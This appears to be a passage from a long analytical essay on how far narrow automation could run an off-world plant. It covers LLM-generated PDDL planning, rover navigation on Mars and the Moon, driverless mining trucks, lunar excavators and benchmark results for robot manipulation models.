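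A language model can instead write the PDDL files and leave the search to a classical planner. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 106 problems described in ordinary English. The system writes the files, checks their syntax, runs a planner and checks the resulting plan for mistakes, repeating these steps as needed. It solved 89.6% of the problems. When the same language model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself, it solved 74.5% and failed on every problem with more than 100 objects.

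In nine of the 106 problems, the new system produced a plan that looked valid but failed in the test environment. Without the step that checks the plan for mistakes, this happened 28 times. A typical mistake was moving a ring from underneath another ring on the same peg. The English description didn't include this restriction, and the language model had left it out of the preconditions.

### Writing and correcting the model

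A planner's guarantee applies only to the model it receives. Suppose the soil in the pit is harder than the designers thought, and digging takes two units of charge instead of one. The planner still returns the same five steps. The rover charges, drives out and digs, but then its battery runs out and it is stuck in the pit with a full bucket.

If someone corrects the number, the planner correctly reports that no plan exists, because a round trip now takes four units and the battery holds three. The plant still needs soil, so an engineer might put a charger at the pit, fit a bigger battery, fill the bucket halfway or dig somewhere else. A faster search will not find these options, because none of them is in the model.

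*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) reports two kinds of failure in planning with models that a neural network learned from examples. The planner produced plans that could not be carried out when the model wrongly allowed an action, and it often found no plan at all when the model wrongly ruled out a necessary one.

Tests on real robots also suggest that many failures come from the planning model and the sensing that supplies its facts. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that learns planning models from demonstrations by robots. Of its failures while planning new tasks, 53.4% came from misidentifying objects or getting their locations wrong, 33.3% from actions or facts missing from the model, and 13.3% from misreading the goal. An automatic check had already repaired every fault it looked for in the learned models, such as bad grammar and contradictory conditions.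 A program can find contradictions by examining the model alone, but it must compare the model with the world to find missing actions or facts.

Planning errors in *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025) came from misinterpreting the domain's constraints and were unrelated to the number of objects in a problem, so size is not the main problem here either.

Machines can make some corrections themselves. A rover can measure the charge it uses on each dig and update the number. *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that improves its planning model from experience in a kitchen. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) gives an example in which a simulated robot fails to take a potato out of a fridge because the door is shut. A language model then has to determine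 whether the robot skipped an action or the planning model lacks an effect. The simulator makes this much easier by reporting that the door is not open. A digger that stalls in a pit may report only that its motor is drawing too much current, which could have several causes.

A factory is easier to model than a mine, because people designed the factory and already have descriptions of its machines, while nobody has such a description of the ground under a mine. *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation* (2025) presents a method for generating a complete PDDL domain from engineers' models of a production system, once the engineers have labelled the parts that matter for planning.

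Experts also have to keep a model up to date. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) gives the example of testing computer games, where people write the planning model once and revise it only after a major change to the game. The developers make those changes themselves, so they know when the model is out of date. A mine's operators may not find out that their model is wrong until a digger stops working. With nobody on call, the plant would have to detect the error and rewrite the model itself.

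## How well do machines sense, drive and dig on unprepared ground?

The rover in the planning example ran out of battery because its model had the wrong figure for the soil. To correct that figure, a machine has to measure the ground and keep track of where it took each measurement. Driverless trucks find their way around mapped mines every day, and NASA's rovers cross unvisited ground on Mars, though slowly. NASA has never operated a machine on the Moon whose main job was digging.

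### How a machine finds its position

On Earth, the simplest way for a machine to find its position is by satellite. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. A second receiver at a known spot nearby measures the errors in the signals and broadcasts corrections, which let a truck find its position to within a few centimetres.

Without satellite positioning, a machine can estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels and tracking its heading with gyroscopes, but the errors add up. A heading that is wrong by one degree puts the machine 1.7 metres to one side after 100 metres. Wheels also slip in loose soil, so they may turn far enough for ten metres of travel while the machine moves only four. Visual odometry can detect this slip by following rocks and other features from one camera image to the next and calculating how far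 the camera has moved.

Cameras can also measure distance. If two cameras sit side by side, a rock appears at different places in their two images, and the shift shrinks as the rock gets further away. The distance is

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B is the gap between them and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of 40 centimetres, a rock ten metres away shifts by 80 pixels. If the software misjudges the shift by a quarter of a pixel, the distance is wrong by about three centimetres. At 40 metres, the same mistake puts the rock half a metre out of place. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, loses much less accuracy with distance and also works in the dark.

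The machine combines these measurements into a map, often a grid that stores the height of each small patch of ground. It places each rock relative to its own estimated position, so an error in that estimate also distorts the map. If the estimate has drifted by the time the machine returns to a place it has already mapped, the rocks there appear to have moved. The software uses the size of this shift to calculate the drift, then spreads the correction back along the route.

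Good navigation software also estimates its own error. Suppose a rover's wheels and gyroscopes put it 100 metres from its lander, with a typical error of two metres. A camera sighting of the lander gives 97 metres, with a typical error of one metre. The standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its error:

(100/2² + 97/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 97.6 metres

The combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either measurement alone. If the calculated error grows past a set limit, the rover can stop and look for a landmark. A narrow system can use this to detect that it is leaving its range, but only if its designers got the error figures right. If the wheels slip more than the designers assumed, the software will calculate a small error even though its estimated position is wrong.

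### Landmarks, light and dust on the Moon

The Moon has no positioning satellites of its own. NASA (2026) plans to seek a network of relay satellites for communication and navigation there. NASA's landers also carry small laser reflectors as permanent location markers, though these mainly help spacecraft in orbit or landing.

The ISRU Pilot Excavator (IPEx), a 30-kilogram robot NASA is developing to dig lunar soil, would use its lander as a landmark instead. ISRU stands for in-situ resource utilisation, which means making useful products from material found at the site. *The IPEx Autonomy Test-Site*, by Cloud, Nick and colleagues, describes a mission in which the robot drives up to 70 kilometres within an area of about 750 square metres. If its position error grew by 1% of the distance it drove, and it never corrected this, it would end up 700 metres out in a work area 27 metres across. It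 can avoid this by repeatedly checking markers on the lander, which is always close by. A mine several kilometres wide would need many such landmarks.

Cameras will also struggle with the light near the Moon's south pole, where NASA wants to work because craters there may hold ice. An object of height H casts a shadow of length

L = H / tan(θ)

where θ is the height of the Sun above the horizon, as an angle. At 89 degrees south the Sun never gets above about 2.5 degrees, so a rock one metre tall casts a shadow about 23 metres long. Navigation software can mistake the shadow for an obstacle or miss a real one inside it. At 85 degrees south, Cloud and colleagues calculate, the side of a lander gets about nine times as much sunlight as the level ground next to it. A camera that exposes the lander correctly may show the ground as nearly black.

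The Perseverance rover on Mars has to stop in mid-afternoon when it is driving towards the Sun, because the low Sun causes glare in its navigation cameras, according to Punto Informatico's *Perseverance*. Near the lunar pole, the Sun is that low all day.

Apollo astronauts found distances hard to judge on the Moon because there were no trees or buildings for comparison. Featureless ground causes a similar problem for paired cameras, since the software has few points to match between the two images. Lunar dust is abrasive, and its finest grains pick up electric charge and stick to lenses. *ISRU Pilot Excavator (IPEx) Technology Readiness Level 5 Design Overview*, by Schuler, Smith and colleagues, describes a robotic excavator with camera shields that use electric fields to remove dust. Lidar would help in shadow, but it adds weight, uses power and has a window that dust can cover.

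### Driving where nobody has been

The Mars rover Perseverance provides the best evidence of how well a machine can drive over unprepared ground. Verma's *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) reports that the rover's total distance reached 45.22 kilometres on 11 October 2026, the longest drive on another world. It has steered itself for about 90% of that distance. The figure for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity was about 5%, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026).

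The rover builds a three-dimensional map from its camera images as it moves, then ranks possible paths. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) describes how a second program checks the top-ranked paths. The program estimates the highest and lowest point each wheel could reach, rather than exactly how the rover will sit on the ground, and tests whether the rover would be safe in the worst case. If none of these paths passes, the program works through the whole list, which takes a lot of computing time.

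On its longest day's drive, the Perseverance rover covered 411.7 metres in about four hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). That is about 94 metres an hour, much slower than a person walks. Its average since landing, about 23 metres per Martian day, understates how far it can drive in a day because it spends much of its time studying rocks.

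The 90% figure also leaves out much of the work people do. Mission staff choose the waypoints, except on the two drives Claude planned. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) puts the longest stretch without help from Earth at hundreds of metres. It adds that engineers on Earth still check the rover's arm movements for collisions before the arm carries them out.

Maps of the ground's shape can also make a smooth patch of sand look safe even though the wheels will slip or sink in it. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) tries to address this weakness. In 2005 Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple, and people on Earth spent 39 Martian days analysing the problem and planning its escape.

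One way to avoid slipping is to classify the terrain. A neural network labels each patch of an image as, say, bedrock, loose stones or sand, and the route planner avoids the patches where slipping is likely. *Learning to Drive on Mars* proposes keeping the map of the ground's shape and adding learned estimates like these to it, because the map provides safety guarantees and works where there is little data to train a network.

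Perseverance can now drive over rougher ground than when it landed. After running thousands of simulations, engineers raised its tilt limit to 24 degrees and reduced the clearance it needs under its body to 20 centimetres. They also gave it tables of expected slip. All these improvements came from people who studied the rover's difficulties and rewrote its limits, so they are evidence for supervised operation, not for machines that can extend their own abilities.

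After a recent upgrade, the rover no longer needs help to work out where it is at the end of a drive, because it can compare its own pictures with images from orbit. Next Wave Wire's *NASA's Mars Rover Nears Marathon Mark* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 25 centimetres. A lunar rover could try the same method, since orbiters have photographed the Moon in detail too. Near the poles, though, long shadows move during the lunar day, so the same ground can look different in two pictures.

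Rover software can also select some of what a rover studies. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes how Opportunity's software detected interesting rocks during long drives and took more pictures of them. A later version pointed Curiosity's ChemCam instrument. On Perseverance, an X-ray instrument called PIXL measures what a rock is made of and adjusts its data collection according to the result, but scientists decided beforehand what it should look for. A mining robot might use the same ability to find richer soil.

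### Driverless mines

Trucks in mines drive much faster than Mars rovers and carry hundreds of tonnes, but their job is easier. Surveyors map the haul roads, and a central program gives each truck a route and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it. The truck follows the mapped line by satellite positioning while its sensors check for obstacles. If something blocks the road, the truck stops, and a controller decides what to do.

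The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu introduced a commercial system for driverless hauling in 2008 and has now put 1,000 very large autonomous trucks into service, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). The company says its customers have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes of material with the system. That is about 40 million full loads for a truck like the 1,000th, which carries 290 tonnes.

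The Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 autonomous vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, according to Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026). The companies involved at Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Australia, say that 78 trucks converted to run autonomously have moved over 500 million tonnes there (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026).

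The work can be repetitive. At a mine in Sweden, Volvo's driverless trucks moved nearly 700,000 tonnes of rock from a quarry to a dam on the same site in more than 11,000 trips, according to Truck News' *Volvo, Boliden move 700,000 tonnes autonomously at Swedish mine*. On average, a truck carried a little over 60 tonnes and drove about five kilometres per trip. The mining company Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Western Australia have an even more restricted job, because they follow rails. Autonomous drilling rigs move between positions that engineers have marked on a plan.

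Mines prepare carefully before they let trucks drive alone. EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026), a company announcement, describes six converted trucks that began working at a gold mine without safety drivers. EACON first tested them at another site, and the gold mine needed changes to its infrastructure. The trucks worked only day shifts at first, while the site team trained for nights. The start was cautious even though EACON says it has automated over 2,500 trucks, which have driven 120 million kilometres.

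The mines also need people afterwards. Evans (2026) reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that mine operators are redefining jobs and retraining workers. In Sweden, Volvo supplied maintenance and operational support as well as trucks. Machines are taking over part of the upkeep too. Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck* mentions autonomous water trucks that help maintain the roads.

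Mines keep people on foot out of autonomous areas and put tracking devices on vehicles that still have drivers. These precautions don't prevent every accident. In 2014 an autonomous truck at a mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a manned water cart, and the two collided.

These fleets are strong evidence that supervised operation works on a large scale, but figures for tonnes hauled and kilometres driven don't show how often somebody had to intervene.

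### Why digging is harder than driving

A digger changes the ground with every scoop, whereas a truck barely changes the road, so the digger's map is soon out of date. It also has to push against material whose strength isn't visible.

Engineers can estimate the force on a blade with a formula. In a simplified form, it is

F = w(ρgd²N₁ + cdN₂)

where w is the width of the blade, d is its depth, ρ is the density of the soil and g is the strength of gravity. The cohesion c measures how strongly the grains stick together. N₁ and N₂ are numbers that depend on the angle of the blade and the friction in the soil. If the blade goes twice as deep, the part of the force that comes from the soil's weight becomes four times as large, and the part that comes from cohesion doubles.

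Gravity on the Moon is a sixth of Earth's, but this reduces only the part of the digging resistance that comes from the soil's weight. It also cuts the digger's own weight to a sixth, and the wheels need that weight for grip. A 30-kilogram robot presses on the ground with about 290 newtons on Earth and less than 50 on the Moon, so it could easily pull itself along the surface instead of cutting into it. IPEx has hollow, scooped drums at both ends of its body that dig in opposite directions, so their forces largely cancel out.

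The formula assumes uniform soil, but real ground rarely is. The blade may hit a buried stone or a packed layer. The sides of the hole may collapse, and the loose soil that falls in is weaker than the soil around it. Digging software therefore has to plan ahead and also react to the forces on the blade.

Researchers often train such software in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) represents the ground as particles. *In-Situ Soil-Property Estimation and Bayesian Mapping with a Simulated Compact Track Loader* (2025) studies how a machine could estimate soil properties as it works and map them. That would give a planner the soil figures missing from the rover example, though a simulated machine works in soil that follows the simulator's equations.

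*Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) moved software from simulation to a real 12-tonne excavator with legs as well as wheels. The machine locates rocks with lidar and a pair of cameras, and estimates the forces in its arm from the pressure in its hydraulic cylinders. A person decides which rock is worth moving and marks five pixels on it in the camera image, which takes only a few seconds. The machine then tracks the rock by itself.

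*From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) proposes a learned system that chooses its targets and digs continuously. If such systems work reliably, an excavator could do a whole job without anyone marking rocks for it.

Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2023 that an autonomous excavator had built a dry-stone wall about 65 metres long and six metres high. The machine picked up boulders and scanned them, and a program worked out where each would fit. The boulders were all different, so narrow software can handle a lot of variety if it can measure the differences that matter. The excavator could see the whole surface of a boulder before placing it, but a digger can't see the soil it is about to cut.

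Engineers at the Chinese technology company Baidu reported in 2021 that their excavator could run for 24 hours without human help, moving nearly as much material per hour as an experienced operator. That is impressive for one machine, but if a thousand machines each needed help once every 24 hours, the fleet would need help about 42 times an hour.

### Lunar diggers so far

According to Cloud and colleagues, NASA's missions have dug up only tens of kilograms of lunar soil in total, using astronauts' tools or equipment on exploration spacecraft. IPEx is meant to dig up to 10,000 kilograms in 11 days, enough for a later pilot plant to extract 1,000 kilograms of oxygen. Cloud and colleagues expect demand to reach tens or hundreds of tonnes of soil a year by the start of the next decade, and eventually thousands.

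At the planned rate of 42 kilograms an hour, IPEx would need 238 of the 264 hours in its 11-day mission, leaving only about a day for delays. Opportunity was stuck in sand for more than three times as long as the IPEx mission would last. IPEx is meant to operate under supervision, though, so people on Earth could help to free it if it got stuck.

The robot is also meant to drive at 30 centimetres a second, about 11 times Perseverance's speed on its longest day of driving. It is designed only for rocks up to 7.5 centimetres high and slopes up to 15 degrees, and it has no suspension or separate steering. *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) describes a more ambitious lunar rover that would cover 2,000 kilometres in four years at about one kilometre an hour. Controllers on Earth couldn't steer it at that pace, because it would often lack a radio link. It would have to drive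 reliably by day and night with less supervision than today's Mars rovers get.

Cloud and colleagues test IPEx inside a dark tent in Florida, where powerful lamps imitate the low Sun and a full-size model stands in for the lander. The team cleared the local soil of plants and larger stones, then scattered rocks as obstacles, and was still working on adding craters. The soil reflects more than twice as much light as the Moon's surface. The tent is a reasonable place to test how the robot navigates, but tests there can't show how lunar soil behaves in lunar gravity.

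Schuler and colleagues tested the motors separately in vacuum chambers, some containing dust. They measured how each wheel motor responds to different loads, speeds and temperatures, then derived an equation that calculates the load from the motor's readings. If the robot reaches the Moon, engineers could use the equation to learn about the forces on its wheels and to spot faults. When Schuler and colleagues described the design in 2024, the robot had not been assigned to a mission. NASA's overview page, *ISRU Pilot Excavator*, describes it as still in development.

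Several companies are at a similar stage. The start-up Starpath took a digging and hauling rover to a NASA vacuum chamber that can reproduce lunar temperatures, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Starpath tests lunar excavation rover at NASA Marshall* (2025). Astroport and Astrolab tested a drum excavator in a simulated site-preparation job on Earth, according to Equipment World's *Construction on the Moon?* (2026). Interlune and the equipment maker Vermeer aim to have a machine for preparing lunar building sites ready by 2028, according to Inside Outer Space (2026).

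MSOLO, a prospecting instrument that identifies gases, reached the Moon in 2025. NASA's *Lunar Resource-Seeking Technologies* counts the flight as a demonstration of the instrument's hardware in lunar conditions. The lander fell on its side, and its drill could move but couldn't dig.

More rovers should follow soon. Gohd (2026), in *A supercomputer is about to launch to the moon*, reported in October 2026 that Astrolab's FLIP rover was ready for launch. In November, NASA announced that it would build PROMISE, a nuclear-powered rover with a one-metre drill, from spare parts and test models of its Mars rovers. NASA plans to launch it in late 2028 to look for ice and other resources near the south pole. PROMISE could teach designers more about the soil, but it is meant to take samples rather than supply a factory.

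### From a prepared mine to a new lunar site

The successful machines repeat the same job, mostly on ground that someone has already mapped, and with people kept out of the way. A lunar site would have some of these advantages.

| Condition | Driverless mine on Earth | New lunar site |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Satellites, to within a few centimetres | Landmarks, cameras and orbital maps |
| Ground | Surveyed roads that crews maintain | Rough ground with little-known soil beneath |
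| Task | The same routes thousands of times | Similar repetition once digging begins |
| People and traffic | Strict rules about who may enter | Nobody to hit |
| Light and dust | Lamps, water trucks and people to clean sensors | Long shadows and clinging dust |
| Repairs | Technicians and spare parts nearby | Only what the mission brought |

One important advantage of the Moon over a mine is that an empty lunar site needs almost none of the elaborate precautions that keep driverless trucks on Earth from killing people. A lunar machine that can't assess an obstacle can also stop and wait without blocking a public road. Cloud and colleagues report that large rocks usually cover less than 1% of the lunar surface, so much of the driving may be simpler than in Perseverance's boulder fields.

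The first machines at a site could supply some of what is missing by mapping the area, setting up markers and leveling the roads that later machines will use. Designers can specify all of these tasks in advance. After a few months, a small site might resemble a mine on Earth in every respect except repairs and dust.

A growing site would keep losing this advantage. If its area doubled every year, the machines would always have worked half of it for less than a year. In the Mercury plan, which grows far faster, nearly all the rock would come from places where no machine had dug before. Narrow machines could survey the surface of each new area before moving in, but they would often learn how strong the soil was only when they started to dig.

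## How reliably can robots handle, assemble and repair things?

A digger that meets harder soil than expected can often dig less at a time and carry on, but assembly leaves less room for error. A robot that misplaces a metal pin by half a millimetre may jam the pin or ruin the part it should fit into. Building and repairing machines on the Moon will constantly require fits this precise. Factory robots achieve them reliably because engineers arrange everything around the robot. Robots that need less preparation have improved very quickly since 2025, but even the best fail several times in a hundred attempts at fairly simple jobs.

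### Why contact is difficult

While a robot arm moves through empty space, an error of half a millimetre rarely matters. Once the arm presses a part against something solid, the same error becomes a force. The arm and the part behave roughly like a stiff spring, so the force is

F = kx

where k is the stiffness and x is the distance between where the controller is trying to put the part and where the solid surface lets it go. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per millimetre, an error of half a millimetre produces 100 newtons, about the weight of ten kilograms on Earth. A softer arm pushes less hard, but it also sags more under a load and places parts less exactly.

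Friction can then lock the parts together. Suppose a robot pushes a pin 10 millimetres wide into a hole 0.05 millimetres wider. If the pin is slightly tilted, it soon touches both sides of the hole. When this happens near the top of the hole, friction at the two points can hold the pin so firmly that pushing harder only tightens it, which engineers call wedging. To avoid it, the tilt must stay below

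θ = c / (μd)

where c is the difference between the two widths, d is the width of the pin and μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.3, the robot can be up to about one degree off. If μ is 0.6, it has only half a degree.

A camera can't measure friction, which depends on surface finish, dirt and lubricant. Clean metal surfaces can also grip each other more strongly in a vacuum than in air, and many ordinary lubricants evaporate there, so friction measured in a workshop on Earth may be wrong for the Moon. Flexible parts such as cables are also hard to handle because they change shape as soon as a gripper lifts them, and the gripper tends to block the camera's view just when a cable's plug reaches the socket.

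People handle objects by touch and hardly notice. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was much easier to make computers match adults at board games and intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes that AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go but could not move the pieces, and that language models that solve olympiad mathematics problems can't write down the answer with a pencil.

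The gap Moravec saw in the machines of his time can shrink. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, including buttoning a shirt and opening a door with a key, which he expected to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the start-up Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Completing a challenge shows that a robot can do the task, but it may have needed many attempts.

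### How factories avoid the problem

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites an industry count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025. Most of them need little dexterity because engineers removed the uncertainty from their tasks beforehand. A fixture, a clamp or cradle made for one part, holds it in the same position every time. Vibrating feeders shake small parts along a track until they all face the same way.

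Designers also change the parts. A sloping edge one millimetre wide around the hole lets the pin start up to a millimetre off centre and slide into place, although the gap on each side is only 0.025 millimetres. Designers replace screws with clips and arrange a product so that the robot can add every part from above. In the 1970s, engineers at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts developed a springy wrist that lets a pin shift and straighten as the sides of the hole push against it, so the robot doesn't have to detect the error.

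Even humanoid robots, which companies promote as fitting into places built for people, get some of this help. In 2025 a Figure 02 humanoid spent ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the factory's wireless network.

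All this preparation suits a lunar plant that makes the same few products for years. It suits repair much less, because a digger with a bent arm no longer fits the cradle that held it during assembly. A robot doing repairs has to adapt its movements to what it finds.

### How robots learn from demonstrations

Researchers mainly try to provide this ability with vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot movements. To train one, people first steer robot arms through a task many times while a computer records the images, joint positions and movements, along with an instruction such as "fold the shirt". The network has usually already been trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can recognise a shirt before it is given any robot data. Training on the recordings then adjusts the network until its movements resemble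 those that people made in the same situations.

Simply copying the average movement would cause accidents. If half the demonstrators reached around the left of a cup and half around the right, the average path would go straight through it. Physical Intelligence's π0 family of models avoids this by learning to turn random numbers into movements. For a demonstrated movement a and a random number ε, training mixes the two:

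m = τa + (1 − τ)ε

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network receives m, τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to output a − ε, the distance from the random number to the demonstrated movement. If the movement was 10 millimetres, the random number was 2 and τ is one half, then m is 6 and the right output is 8.

When the robot is working, the model starts from a new random number and repeatedly adds a small fraction of the network's output until it has a complete movement. Different random numbers can lead the robot around the left or the right of the cup, but rarely through the middle. The model does this for all the joints together, producing a short movement that often lasts about a second. The robot carries out some or all of it, then takes new pictures and starts again.

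A robot that only copies successful demonstrations has trouble once it makes a mistake. If it grips a shirt too far from the corner, it is in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, and its next movement is likely to be worse. Physical Intelligence therefore trained its model π\*0.6 with human corrections and practice as well as demonstrations. TecnoAndroid's *Robot, la nuova era domestica* reports that performance more than doubled in the company's own tests, which included making coffee and assembling boxes.

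The next version, π0.7, also learns from failures. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, each recording comes with notes on its quality and speed, so the company can label poor attempts instead of discarding them. The model combines a language model of four billion parameters with a smaller network that generates the movements. While the robot works, another model generates images of what the next stage should look like.

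### Results in homes, factories and laboratories

*π0.5* (2025) reports that robots running an earlier model succeeded consistently when tested in each of three real homes that were not in the model's training data. The robots put items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink.

The robot maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The company counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure had already trained the robots on these kinds of task elsewhere.

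Success also varies greatly between tasks. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in 2026, and Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists the company's own results for the model.

| Task | Robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Humanoid | 92% |
| Precise insertion | Two arms with grippers | 89.6% |
| Collect a set of tools | Two arms with grippers | 78.9% |
| Pick an object from a table | Humanoid | 68.4% |
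| Pick an object from the floor | Humanoid | 45.7% |
| Close a rubbish bag | Humanoid | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Humanoid | 36% |

The same robot, with the same hands, produced both light bulb results. When it unscrews a bulb, the threads are already aligned. To screw one in, it has to find the start of the thread and keep the bulb straight, which is the pin-and-hole problem again. A repair robot needs both skills, and taking a broken machine apart may well be easier than putting it back together.

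*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor in November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid using it sorted metal brackets into trays on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, with a success rate of 96%. The article doesn't give the number of trials, so 96% could mean 24 out of 25 or 9,600 out of 10,000. DeepMind reports that in over 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow and moving liquid with a pipette, success rates were 30–100% higher than before and work was 20–30% faster.

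If the rate applies to each bracket, a robot working as fast as the one at BMW would make about three mistakes an hour. A person nearby could easily fix that many, but a large unattended plant could not run that way unless the robots noticed and corrected most of their own mistakes. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

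### Independent tests and general-purpose models

Companies choose which tasks to report, so shared tests are a useful check. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms and 18 tasks on real robots. The simulated tasks cover precision, memory, long sequences, unfamiliar surroundings and open-ended instructions. A non-profit foundation runs the leaderboard, which began with 30 robot models.

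GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, controlled robot grippers without any robot training. It looked at camera images and chose where each gripper should go next. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) cites its average success rate as 22.5%, higher than that of every trained robot model then on the leaderboard, which surprised roboticists. However, GPT-6 Astra almost never succeeded on the precision tasks.

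The average is therefore easy to misread, because it depends on which tasks were included. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra did very well on tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Specialised models were better at precise movements. A different model might have come first if the set had included a couple more precision tasks.

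Astra also led a simulated test by the chip maker NVIDIA. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports a success rate of 74.8%, against 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard. Each success cost about $36 in computing. A simpler way of using Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time for about $2 a success, but it took more than 18 seconds to choose each action, whereas specialised models take milliseconds. NVIDIA says rankings on this test correlate strongly with those on RoboArena, a test on real robots.

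*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports that the best general-purpose model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, the best system would complete about nine in ten of those hardest RoboDojo tasks. At the pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months is a short basis for a one-year prediction, but these results make it risky to treat today's failure rates as permanent.

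Some of the slowness comes from the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra tried to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, in a median of 16.6 minutes. After the researchers let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, in a median of four minutes.

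The same article reports a test, published in late November, of nine general-purpose models on a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and could play a toy piano. None of the nine got any laundry into a washing machine. Grasping was the most persistent problem, and in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms.

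Slow repairs would matter less at a lunar plant than in a car factory. A half-hour delay in replacing a digger's wheel would hardly matter. But a robot that has to stop a part from slipping can't wait 18 seconds for its next command, and these large models run in data centres. A plant on Mercury would need one nearby, because each exchange with Earth takes minutes.

People can also try to game leaderboards. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compared seven models in more than 600 paired trials at seven universities and research institutes, with local evaluators choosing the tasks. This variety makes it hard to tune a model to the test. However, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, published by It Can Think, reports that some teams later volunteered as evaluators and did not complete all their assigned comparisons, which it treats as a sign of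 gaming.

### Broad training and narrow jobs

Training one model on many tasks and many robot bodies seems to help, mainly as a starting point. Physical Intelligence reports that a single π0.7 model matched the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts 80% of the time on an industrial arm for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task on that arm. In Figure's home tests, leaving out the company's broad dataset of human behaviour while keeping the same task training reduced the share of trials completed from 56% to 9%.

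These results show that one model can match specialists and that broad data can improve a specialist, but not that a broad model alone does best. Epoch AI found that the best results on harder tasks still relied on extra training for each task, and that robots did none of those tasks reliably enough for wide commercial use. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service built around such training, in which customers upload data from their own robots. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things.

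It is also hard to tell how far these models generalize beyond their training data. π0.7 could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own, but it succeeded with step-by-step spoken coaching. Its training data contained two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and others of an arm putting a bottle into one. *π0.7* (2026) concedes that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations, but argues that such remixing is what combining skills in new ways means.

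A vision-language-action model fine-tuned to sort brackets in one factory is narrow in its use, because people fixed its job in advance. It doesn't fully count as a narrow system, though, because it usually still outputs a movement when it encounters an object unlike anything in its training data. Engineers have to add a separate check that detects unfamiliar objects and stops the arm.

GPT-6 Astra is not a narrow system, so its scores are not evidence that narrow machines are enough, and neither are the Mars drives that Claude planned. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its own models' progress in robotics came from "much more general scaling" rather than a concerted effort on robots. If that continues, the easiest way to get a good repair robot may be to make a more general model and give it a narrow job.

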